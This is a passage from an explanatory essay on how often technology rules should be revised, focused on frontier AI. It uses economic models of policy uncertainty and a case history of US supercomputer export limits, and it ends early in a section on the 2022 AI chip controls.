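# How often to revise rules for fast-moving AI: costs, benefits and evidence

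## Why technology rules are revised and what each revision costs

Technology regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official standards that govern how people may build, sell and use a technology. Most such rules describe what they cover in some detail, such as a maximum level of a pollutant, a class of computer that needs an export licence, or a list of tests that a product must pass before sale. These descriptions fit the technology, at best, when they are drafted. As the technology changes, the rule starts to cover the wrong things. Regulators can leave it alone or revise it, but revision has drawbacks too, and much of the burden falls on people who had made plans based on the old text.

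Regulators of air quality, electricity prices and medicines have long had to decide how often to revise their rules. The question is now pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2022, governments have written rules for these models and for the chips used to train them, and AI companies have written safety rules for themselves. Many of these rules have already changed more than once.

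### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between a technology and its rules the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that it occurs when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Lawmakers usually respond by drafting rules in general terms that name no particular device. Such rules stay current for longer, but they still become outdated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the 1976 US copyright statute, whose drafters tried to be neutral between technologies but did not foresee the disputes over home video recorders and, later, streaming. According to the same article, this leaves lawmakers to either regulate before they have the facts or do nothing.

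As a rule ages, it can come to cover too little or too much, and a rule based on a single number can do both at once. Suppose a law applies to any AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers can build models just under the threshold that do what only models above it used to do, and the law won't cover them. As computing gets cheaper, harmless products also exceed the threshold, and their makers file reports that nobody needs.

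METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the speed of AI progress by estimating each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job, since the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of roughly an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder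 set of tasks.

At seven months per doubling, the time horizon grows a little over threefold in a year and about 35-fold in three. At 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year and, if the pace held, a thousandfold in three. Three years is quick for a statute to go from first draft to full application. Nobody has shown that a rule's fit worsens in step with growing time horizons, and for many rules it surely doesn't (a duty to label AI-generated images has little to do with how long a programming task takes). But a rule that depends on what models can do will go out of date, and sooner than it used to.

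The trend in time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, so a legal rule that applied "above 16 hours" might start to apply four months early or late through measurement error alone.

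METR's own tests have gone out of date in the same way, and a law that names a particular test will go out of date with it. METR published its first task set in March 2025 and enlarged it in January 2026. By May it was warning that the enlarged set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the November results again required harder tasks.

### The legal devices

Drafters can change a rule, or soften the change, in several ways. The time between changes is the *revision interval*. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag* puts the usual interval between reviews at three to five years for utilities whose prices a regulator caps.

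A sunset clause or a review clause can set a date for reconsidering a rule, and the two differ in what happens if nobody acts. A *sunset clause* ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A *review clause* requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force even if nobody does the review. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Wiener count the US Environmental Protection Agency's five-year reviews of its national air-quality standards among the best-established examples.

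Other mechanisms respond to events. A *threshold* is a number above which a rule applies. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A *trigger* is a measurable event that starts a revision, such as a model passing a set test of laboratory skill. A proposal in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online series, is to go further and pass laws now with provisions that would apply automatically as AI has particular effects.

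Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* points out that the AI Act lists technological breakthroughs and new risks among the grounds for revising it, but only permits the European Commission to propose a revision on those grounds and does not require it to. The Act does schedule reviews, yearly for the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses and every four years for governance, but the article calls both intervals glacial by the standards of digital technology.

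Some legal tools allow regulators to change rules more quickly. The European Commission can use a *delegated act* to change parts of an EU law without a new vote on the law itself. Under the AI Act, it can add uses to the high-risk list this way. In the US, an agency can issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, used one in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

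Two more devices protect people who acted before a rule changed. *Grandfathering* lets products or activities that predate a rule keep their earlier treatment, as when a new wiring code doesn't apply to old houses. A *savings clause* lets transactions already under way finish under the old rule, so a shipment at sea when a new export ban begins can still be delivered. A regime that combines several of these devices and plans from the start for monitoring and updating is called *adaptive regulation*. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies.

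### What a revision buys, and the first of its costs

A good revision fits a rule to current facts by closing gaps that have opened since the last version and removing duties that no longer protect anyone. Governments are worse at removing duties than at closing gaps. Warren and Wilkening, two economists who study why regulation persists, observe that it often outlives its usefulness, that "temporary" help for infant industries continues long after they have matured, and that deregulating transport, power and communications has often produced large gains in productivity. They weigh a rule's benefit today against later losses that may last a long time. A credible plan to revise the rule shortens the period of losses, which makes it easier to justify a rule that is useful now but may not be in five years.

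Against this stand four costs: the compliance burden, policy uncertainty, lost credibility and stockpiling.

The most obvious burden of a revision is compliance. Each time, firms must read the new text, get legal advice, change products, retrain staff and redo their records. The agency must gather evidence, draft the revision, consult on it and defend it in court, using staff who could have been enforcing the existing rule. Much of this work is the same for a small change as for a large one, which is a reason to save up small changes and make them together.

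### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

Policy uncertainty means not knowing which rule will apply when an investment or product is finished. It does damage before any rule changes, and sometimes even if no rule ever changes.

Suppose a firm must spend 10 to comply with a rule, and there is an even chance that the regulator will soon change the rule and make the spending useless. If the firm complies at once, it expects to waste half of the 10, or 5. If it waits until the matter is settled, it wastes nothing but loses 2, say in delayed sales. So it waits, and is better off by 3 on average. The cost of complying with a new rule doesn't affect this comparison, because the firm would have to pay it either way. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open the *option value* of waiting.

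In this example, waiting saves the firm money on average whenever the chance of a rule change is above one in five, the point at which the expected waste equals the waiting cost of 2. A regulator could get the firm to comply sooner with a fine that raised the cost of waiting above 5, but half the time the firm would then spend the 10 for nothing. The other approach is to let more of the work carry over. If at least 60% of the spending would still be useful under the new rule, the expected waste falls to 2 or less and the firm has no reason to wait. This is why revisions that keep the same reporting formats and change only the numbers are cheap.

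Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, expresses the same idea as a formula. In his model, a government cuts a tax on investment, and investors think there is some chance each year, π, that the old tax will return. Moving a unit of capital into the favoured activity has an unrecoverable cost of ε, and moving it out again has an unrecoverable cost of θ. Even investors who don't mind risk then demand an extra return of π(ε + θ), beyond what would cover the cost of moving in. If entry and exit costs add up to three-quarters of the capital, offsetting a 10% chance of reversal takes a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points, and offsetting a 20% chance takes 15 points. A reform that raised returns by 10 points would do investment more harm than good if investors put the chance of its collapse above 13.3%.

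Rodrik was writing about indebted countries in the 1980s, and he assumed the three-quarters figure, which he thought reasonable, rather than measuring it. But the same structure applies to technology rules, where the harm is the chance of a change multiplied by the money the change would strand. Grandfathering and savings clauses reduce the harm by reducing the amount stranded.

The evidence from real firms mostly agrees. CFA Institute (2016) summarises a study of 10,278 US companies between 1987 and 2013, in which periods of high policy uncertainty were followed by lower investment for up to eight quarters. Such periods tend to be bad in other ways too, so it is debatable how much of the drop policy uncertainty caused. *Investment Responses to Tax* provides a cleaner test by comparing firms on either side of sharp eligibility cutoffs for an investment incentive. Firms exposed to high uncertainty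 chose to "wait and see" despite generous terms, while sheltered firms responded strongly. But that uncertainty was about the economy in general, so the study supports the idea that uncertainty delays investment more than it measures the effect of changing rules.

*Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* poses a serious challenge to the standard result that uncertainty delays investment. It argues that this result comes from models of prices, which fluctuate constantly, whereas tax rates tend to stay fixed for years and then jump. Uncertainty about a variable that moves this way does not necessarily delay investment. Regulation looks much more like a tax rate than a price, and a firm that expects the next jump to hurt it has a reason to invest sooner.

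### Stockpiling

Stockpiling means buying, shipping or building early to get ahead of an expected restriction. Suppose a company uses a fixed number of chips each month and learns that a ban will begin in six months. Before the ban, it buys eighteen months' supply and uses six months' worth. It has a year's supply left when the ban begins, so the ban doesn't start to hurt it until a year later. If the regulator revises the limit every year and the company sees each revision coming, the restriction may never hurt it.

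Regulators have to weigh stockpiling against the option value of waiting when they decide how much notice to give. Long notice and a clear timetable help firms that mean to comply, but long notice also gives stockpilers time to buy. The risk of stockpiling is much of the case for the interim final rule in export control, where the agency wants the limit in force before buyers can react and is willing to write it without first hearing from those affected. A rule about safety testing usually gives firms nothing to hoard, so the argument for surprise is weak, although a developer may still rush out a model to qualify for grandfathering.

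### Why a ruler free to change course may not be believed

Credibility is how far people expect an announced rule to be kept and enforced. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper about economic policy, is the classic account of how governments lose it. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there, but people can see that once houses are up, the best course will be to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Each of the government's decisions was the best one available at the time. But people chose where to live based on what they expected the government to do later, and once they have built, the government's decision can no longer affect that choice, so it stops taking the effect into account.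 A government that could bind itself would do better than one that always picks the best option at the moment, even if the second government is well-meaning and perfectly informed.

Compliance deadlines can fail in the same way. Suppose a regulator gives firms two years to meet a new standard. The deadline is easy to enforce if most firms are ready by then, but if most are not, enforcement would shut down much of the industry, and the sensible choice is to postpone. Firms can foresee this, so each has less reason to prepare, and the postponement they expected happens. Rodrik described the same problem in economic reform, where a policy can fail simply because everyone expected it to.

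Doubt about how long a policy will last can also weaken its effect while it is in force. The United States cut taxes on dividends and capital gains in 2003, and researchers have found no statistically significant effect on investment. In *Capital Tax Reforms with Policy Uncertainty*, Ábrahám, Brendler and Cárceles-Poveda show that a model can account for this if firms in it think the cuts may be repealed in any period. Other explanations may also fit.

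Kydland and Prescott's argument allows a government to commit in advance to a rule that changes with the facts. They note that uncertainty is not their central issue, since a policy can consist of functions "contingent upon observables". Such a rule might set a threshold that rises each year by a published formula, or a trigger tied to a test result. A government loses credibility when it makes a change that nobody could have predicted from the rule as announced, or one that everybody predicted because the announcement was never believable. Writing such rules for AI is difficult because a formula needs a quantity to track, and the available measures keep needing correction.

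### How often to revise

Bennear and Wiener say that reviews should be more frequent the faster relevant conditions change and the more reviewers can expect to learn, and less frequent the more the reviews cost the agency and society. They add that agencies sometimes put off reviews for fear of unsettling the people affected. They also call the best frequency "an understudied variable". The US statutes they surveyed that require reviews at fixed intervals seldom give a reason for the interval.

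Other fields have not got much further. CAREC's *Step 11*, guidance for energy regulators, says that no period between reviews of a utility's prices is clearly best, and advises weighing stability against administrative cost. *Frequencies of decision making and monitoring in adaptive resource management* (Williams and Johnson, 2017) is one of the few formal treatments of how often to revisit decisions. It deals with natural resources, where managers decide, watch how the system responds and decide again.

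A simple model makes the principle exact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let each revision cost K. Let v be the speed at which the technology moves away from the rule, so that t years after the last revision the gap is vt. Let the yearly loss from the gap be c(vt)², where c converts the gap into money. The square means that a small mismatch does little harm and a large one does a great deal. If the regulator revises every T years, the loss built up over one interval is cv²T³/3. Adding K and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

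K/T + cv²T²/3

The first term falls as the interval lengthens and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the two effects balance, at

T = (3K / 2cv²)^(1/3)

With K = 12 and cv² = 18, the fraction is 36/36 and the best interval is one year. Other intervals compare as follows.

| Interval | Yearly cost of revising | Yearly loss from an outdated rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 | 0.4 | 48.4 |
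| 6 months | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 year | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 years | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 years | 4 | 54 | 58 |

Revising every nine or fifteen months, instead of at the best interval of one year, would raise the total cost by only 5% to 8%. Revising every two years would raise it by two-thirds, and revising every six months would raise it by about two-fifths.

If the technology moves twice as fast, the best interval between revisions drops from a year to about 7.6 months. If a revision costs eight times as much, the interval doubles to two years. Bennear and Wiener describe frequency as varying "in direct proportion" to the rate of change, but in this model it rises more slowly, in proportion to the speed raised to the power two-thirds. For AI, the move from a seven-month doubling time to one of 3.6 months nearly doubles the speed, provided that the gap grows with the number of doublings. That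 assumption is a guess, but if it holds, a yearly revision that used to be right should now come about every eight months.

The two-thirds power has some support from economics, where almost the same mathematics describes shops that pay a fixed cost to change a price while inflation moves the right price away from the one on the label. *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices*, by Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, tested that theory on the prices of 506 goods in Argentina from 1988 to 1997, when inflation went from almost 5,000% a year to zero. At high inflation, the frequency of price changes rose with inflation to a power between one-half and two-thirds, close to the prediction. At low inflation, the frequency did not respond to inflation, because shops were changing prices for other reasons, such as a supplier's costs. Something similar probably holds for rules. When a technology is barely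 changing, the timing of revisions will depend mostly on accidents, court rulings and elections, and little on the technology's speed. Unlike shopkeepers, though, regulators usually cannot see the losses from being out of date.

Shops facing inflation also set each new price a little high and let inflation catch up, which the model leaves out. A regulator could likewise write the rule to fit the technology expected halfway through the interval. With the same numbers, this cuts the loss at any given interval to a quarter, lengthens the best interval from 12 months to 19, and lowers the yearly total from 18 to about 11. The gain depends on knowing v, because a regulator who aims ahead but misjudges the speed has a rule that fits badly from the first day.

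### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is that people act before the rule changes. It treats the technology as drifting away from the rule on its own, whereas real firms influence where it goes. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated companies that learn to sit just inside a regulatory line. When the regulator only kept updating precise rules, the simulation produced what the paper calls a "regulatory chase cycle". Crowding at the line was not statistically lower than under precise rules that never changed, and harm to consumers fell by only 0.008 on the simulation's scale. A version that added a memory of past conduct, partly random inspections and checks on real outcomes cut harm by 0.025, about three times as much. The paper warns that once firms have learned how the regulator decides, they can game quick revision too. The firms are simulated, so the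 sizes of these effects should not be taken literally. But the warning does count against the formula-driven rule that Kydland and Prescott's argument favours, because evaders can plan around the same formula that investors rely on.

Revisions can also be mistaken. The model resets the gap to zero each time, which is only right if the regulator always finds the right answer. A shorter interval leaves less time to see how the last version worked, so the next is more likely to respond to noise. Kydland and Prescott tried a procedure in which policymakers estimate how an economy behaves, set the best policy, and estimate again once behaviour shifts in response. In most of their examples the procedure settled down, but the result was short of the best. In some plausible examples it never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

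K, which covers everything a revision costs, is not fixed, because part of it depends on how often revisions come. A firm that has seen three versions of a rule in two years will reasonably expect a fourth and put off complying with the third. If yearly revision doubled K from 12 to 24, the best interval would lengthen from 12 months to about 15. The change is modest because the interval grows with the cube root of K. But this assumes that firms still comply in the end. If they stop believing that any version will be enforced, a revision no longer closes the gap, and the formula can't be used to decide how often to revise.

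## US supercomputer export limits, reviewed every six months

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a US company needed an export licence to sell China or Russia a computer faster than a set limit. The limit depended on the buyer's country and was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, so the limit kept going out of date. Between January 1996 and January 2002, the government raised it 27-fold for civilian buyers in those two countries, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. For part of that time, the government had promised to review the limit every six months. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined nearly every change and criticized most of what it found.

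### How the limits worked

The Commerce Department adopted MTOPS as its measure in 1991. Manufacturers calculated the ratings for their own chips and computers. The rating measured a machine's theoretical raw speed, and two machines with the same rating could perform quite differently on a real job. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

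The limits were already changing before 1996. In *Computers* (1994), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) raised the official threshold for a supercomputer, previously 195 MTOPS. By 1995, most exports above 1,500 MTOPS needed a licence.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to the 28 countries in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. For tier 2, which included South Korea, South Africa and much of Latin America, the limit was 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Its limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo. The government later changed the rules for tier 3.

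| Announced | Licence needed above | Months since last change | Basis for the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military), 7,000 (civilian) | | For 7,000, a Stanford forecast of what would be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (military, from January 2000), 12,300 (civilian) | 42 | Four- and eight-processor Intel machines expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | 7 | Chips expected within six months |
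| August 2000 | 28,000 (both) | 6 | An eight-processor machine expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 | Widely available computers, including clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 49 | Computing capacity available abroad |

The limits did not change for three and a half years, and then the civilian limit doubled about every six months from July 1999 to January 2002. Faster chips partly explain the pace. The fastest processor that GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) listed as on the market in October 1999 was rated at about 2,500 MTOPS. By the following autumn, manufacturers expected to have one rated at 6,100, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

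### The six-month promise and Congress's brakes

On 1 July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review and update the limits every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) repeated the promise and gave two purposes for it: keeping up with hardware, and identifying any risk from sales to particular buyers and countries. The administration kept roughly to the schedule for eighteen months. President Clinton left office ten days after the January 2001 announcement. Under President Bush the next change took a year, and the one after that took four. The promise was only a policy, and it seems to have lapsed after the change of administration.

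Each revision was quick to make. The January 2001 rule took effect nine days after the announcement and had no comment period, because US law exempts rules on foreign affairs from the usual notice. Every change also loosened the limits, which made the revisions less disruptive than frequent tightening would have been. Nobody had a reason to stockpile before a change, and no firm's efforts to comply were wasted. A buyer who wanted a machine just above the limit might even have benefited from waiting for the next rise.

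Congress was more worried about sales to weapons programmes. After the 1996 change, 17 US computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997, Congress wrote its own conditions into the annual defence authorisation act. Sellers now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and a single objection meant that the seller needed a licence. The President could raise this notice level, but the new level could take effect only 180 days after Congress received a presidential report on how far other countries could supply such computers, all potential military uses of the computers, and what those uses would mean for US national security.

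The 180-day wait applied only to the notice level, and the President could raise the licence level at once. In July 1999 the civilian licence level rose immediately to 12,300 MTOPS, while the notice level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. During those months a company selling a 10,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese bank needed no licence, but it had to give notice, and the Pentagon could still object. A rise therefore took effect in two stages, and agencies could watch individual sales in between. That was a sensible precaution for a rule that was loosening fast. But because the wait was about as long as the six months between reviews, the notice level was always about one revision behind.

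Congress then shortened the wait to 60 days for any level that the President submitted from 30 October 2000 onwards, according to the notes to *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The August 2000 level still had to wait 180 days, while the January 2001 level waited only 60. The notice level rose from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001 and to 85,000 on 20 March, so exporters worked under the 28,000 MTOPS level for 22 days.

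The President could remove a country from tier 3 on 120 days' notice, but Congress prohibited removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which meant China and Russia.

### What the revisions achieved

The clearest gain was less licensing work. GAO found that applications for computer export licences fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals from 395 to 42. The Commerce Department had denied only one of the 1995 applications, though exporters withdrew 63 and may have expected a refusal for some of those. Recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330 over the same two years. GAO cautioned that the new controls might not account for all of these changes, and the market was already growing quickly. But under the old limit of 1,500 MTOPS, a large share of those 3,330 machines would have needed licences.

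Without revision, the 1996 limits would soon have covered ordinary office computers. By 2004, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Under those limits, many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

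Something like this did happen with the notice level, which the 1997 law held at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. By October 1999 single chips from AMD and Motorola exceeded that level, so an ordinary one-processor machine could count as a high-performance computer. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries. GAO estimated that 141 of them, or 3.4%, might have been going to military or other sensitive buyers. The law also required the Commerce Department to check each machine above the notice level after delivery. By January 2002 the department had more than 700 checks outstanding in China, where the Chinese government set the schedule. A higher notice level would have left fewer machines to check.

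The January 2002 rise achieved less. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). At that level of sales, the new limit of 190,000 could remove the need for at most 16 applications a year. In terms of the earlier model, the government took on the work of a revision to close a very small gap.

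The rise also had a diplomatic drawback, at least for a while. The United States coordinates its export limits with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 members, and their common level was still 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make agreement on other controls harder. The Commerce Department replied that it had only widened an exception to the common level, and that most members wanted to stop controlling computers entirely. Later events favored the Commerce Department's position. Wassenaar revised its list in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that, a year later, the agency carried out that revision by raising the general control level to 190,000 MTOPS as well.

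### Clusters

The limits applied to individual machines. By the late 1990s, people with modest skills could connect many cheap computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster that worked on one problem. In December 2000 GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit for China and Russia was 28,000. According to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. GAO concluded that the controls could not keep countries of concern from getting computing power above the limit.

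Three weeks later the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, citing clusters as one of its reasons. Raising the limit was one of twelve options GAO had collected from experts. It put the limit above the best-known cluster, which removed an inconsistency. But owners can always add machines to a cluster, so a limit set this way has to keep rising.

The usefulness of clusters remained in dispute. They were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the stand-alone machines US companies sold, and that they did not justify lifting export controls on every class of computer. The State Department thought clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases. Officials within the Defense Department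 also disagreed.

GAO's position shifted. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because of clusters. In 2002 it objected to raising the limit to 190,000, partly because countries of concern would be able to buy machines that they had trouble building. The Commerce Department quoted the 2000 report to dispute the 2002 one. The two views can be consistent, because a limit that does not stop a determined buyer may still cause delay and difficulty. GAO made this point in its reply but did not estimate how much delay or difficulty, so its report gives little help in deciding whether the old limit was worth keeping.

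### Weak justifications, fast or slow

GAO also examined the reports that Congress required with each change, and found every one inadequate. The President's 1999 report left out the effect on national security and justified the new levels by calling computers "widely available" and impossible to control, without defining either term. The Commerce Department replied that these terms require judgment. The August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses of computers below the new limit. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had relied on a 1998 study because they lacked the resources for a new review.

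The report behind the 190,000 limit had a more basic fault in that its forecast was wrong. Under the aim-ahead strategy described earlier, officials had been setting each limit a little above the machines they expected to be common in the coming months. The report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the ten in 2002 and found that only Unisys was producing one and that some of the others had no plans to.

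The forecast came from the computer industry, where a coalition of companies had prompted the change with a letter in August 2001. Company representatives told Defense Department officials that these servers would sell in large numbers and that foreign rivals would capture the market if the limit stayed. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign supply, but senior officials said it lacked the resources. In its reply, the department conceded that the market had developed more slowly than expected, but maintained that computing power was widespread and that the law's fixed list of topics ignored the most important trends. It also denied that the industry's letter was the only reason for the review.

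The analysis was no better when revisions were further apart, although officials with a deadline every six months will tend to reuse old studies. The 1996 change relied on a Stanford study that, in GAO's judgment, offered no empirical evidence that computers below its suggested limits were impossible to control, and nobody assessed what countries of concern would do with the machines. The 2006 change came after a four-year gap, yet GAO could not work out from the agencies' records why they had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over other possible limits (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence. The President's report did not discuss them.

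A likelier cause is that inadequate reports had no consequences. The 1997 law required the President to send a report and wait, after which the new notice level took effect whatever the report contained. GAO twice suggested that Congress consider stronger requirements. The Defense Department argued in 2006 that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and computers became obsolete in three to six years. That is a fair point against the law, but as GAO observed, the President did not use the report to raise it or to ask Congress to change the requirement.

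These findings address whether the reports met the law. A limit can be reasonable even if the argument given for it is poor. The State Department took this position in 2002, accepting several of GAO's criticisms of the analysis but maintaining that exports of fast computers could not be controlled. GAO's work is therefore better evidence of how the government made its decisions than of whether the limits were too high.

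### Did the updates keep a failed measure alive?

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not reflect how fast a computer fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. In December 1997 officials, computer companies and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices to examine the measure. They found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two and expected the errors to grow, although they thought MTOPS still worked for single processors. They also advised re-evaluating any export control measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid. The government was by then reviewing the MTOPS limit every six months, but it did not replace the measure until 2006.

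Frequent updates to the number may have let the government put off dealing with the measure. The same could happen with any legal threshold that combines a number with a measure, such as the limits on AI chips since 2022 and the training-compute thresholds in AI laws.

The timing gives the inference some support. The government raised the limit twice after GAO had reported that experts considered the measure invalid. Each rise relieved computer companies, which had the most reason to demand a better measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a divided industry, with some calling for further rises in the MTOPS limit and others for its abolition. GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, but the Commerce Department called it unnecessary because agencies were already studying the question. The department convened the panel in 2004, in the middle of the long gap between changes to the tier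 3 limit, and the panel agreed on a replacement.

The government had earlier left the limit unchanged for 42 months, from January 1996 to July 1999, and did not replace MTOPS during that time. MTOPS worked better then, so this is an imperfect test, but it counts against the idea that officials would have fixed the measure if they had stopped adjusting the limit.

The 1997 law, which Congress had passed to slow changes to the limit, also made the measure itself harder to replace, because it stated its notice level in MTOPS. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. Partly for this reason, the United States had refused in December 2001 to support a European Union proposal to drop the MTOPS limit on computers. An attempt to repeal the law's computer provisions failed in the House of Representatives in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207.

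The second obstacle was the lack of an agreed successor. Experts had considered counting a computer's processors, so that the limit would not need revising each time chips improved, but they could not agree on what counted as a processor. Another proposal would have tied the limit to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it rose automatically. Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, suggested basing the limit on the speed of chips already in mass production, with a check every six months. That would have been close to the formula-driven rule supported by Kydland and Prescott's argument. One US official objected that a limit tied to sales would not be based on national security. Industry representatives warned that designers could get round any particular benchmark. The State Department wrote in 2002 that agencies and industry had been looking for alternatives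 for over 15 years, and that one candidate, adjusted gigaflops, had the same problems as MTOPS and would be unacceptable to other Wassenaar members.

Both obstacles turned out to be weaker than officials had said. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a measure called adjusted peak performance, expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second, adjusted for a computer's design). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into US rules the following April. Congress had not rewritten the 1997 provisions, which still referred to MTOPS, but the agencies changed the unit anyway once they and their partners had a replacement they wanted. GAO criticised the President's justification at length but did not object to the change of unit.

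The new measure also needed updates, and these were sometimes slow. In December 2009, Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit, and the President's report on the change reached Congress on 7 February 2011, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. After members agreed to another rise in December 2015, the report took about six months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

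The supercomputer case therefore supports only the weaker claim that a government can update a number every six months, on time and at little cost, without repairing the failing measure behind it. It does not prove the stronger claim that the updates kept MTOPS in use, because the law and the search for a substitute could explain most of the delay on their own.

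## US controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the US government again began to limit the computing power that companies could sell to China, this time by controlling the chips that train and run AI models. BIS issued four sets of rules in 26 months. Each revision of the earlier supercomputer limits had loosened them, but the main revisions of the AI chip rules tightened them, so a product designed to be legal under one version could become illegal to sell under the next.

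| Date | Months since last change | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | | Licences for fast AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools going to China | Chinese weapons development, military planning and surveillance |
| 17 October 2023 | 12 | New measures of chip performance, more countries, Chinese-owned companies abroad | Chips just outside the rule were nearly as good; buyers were using third countries |
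| 4 April 2024 | 5½ | Corrections and clarifications | Mistakes in the October 2023 rules |
| 2 December 2024 | 8 | Limits on high-speed memory and more chipmaking tools; 140 additions to a trade blacklist | China's progress towards making its own advanced chips |

### The 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was an interim final rule, and its chip controls took effect two weeks after its release. A savings clause allowed goods already in transit to China on 7 October to complete the journey if they were exported by 7 November. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies continue testing and assembling restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere. For exports not covered by either exception, BIS would normally refuse a licence.

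A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it worked on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length makes their speeds on each comparable. For example, a chip scored 4,800 if it performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

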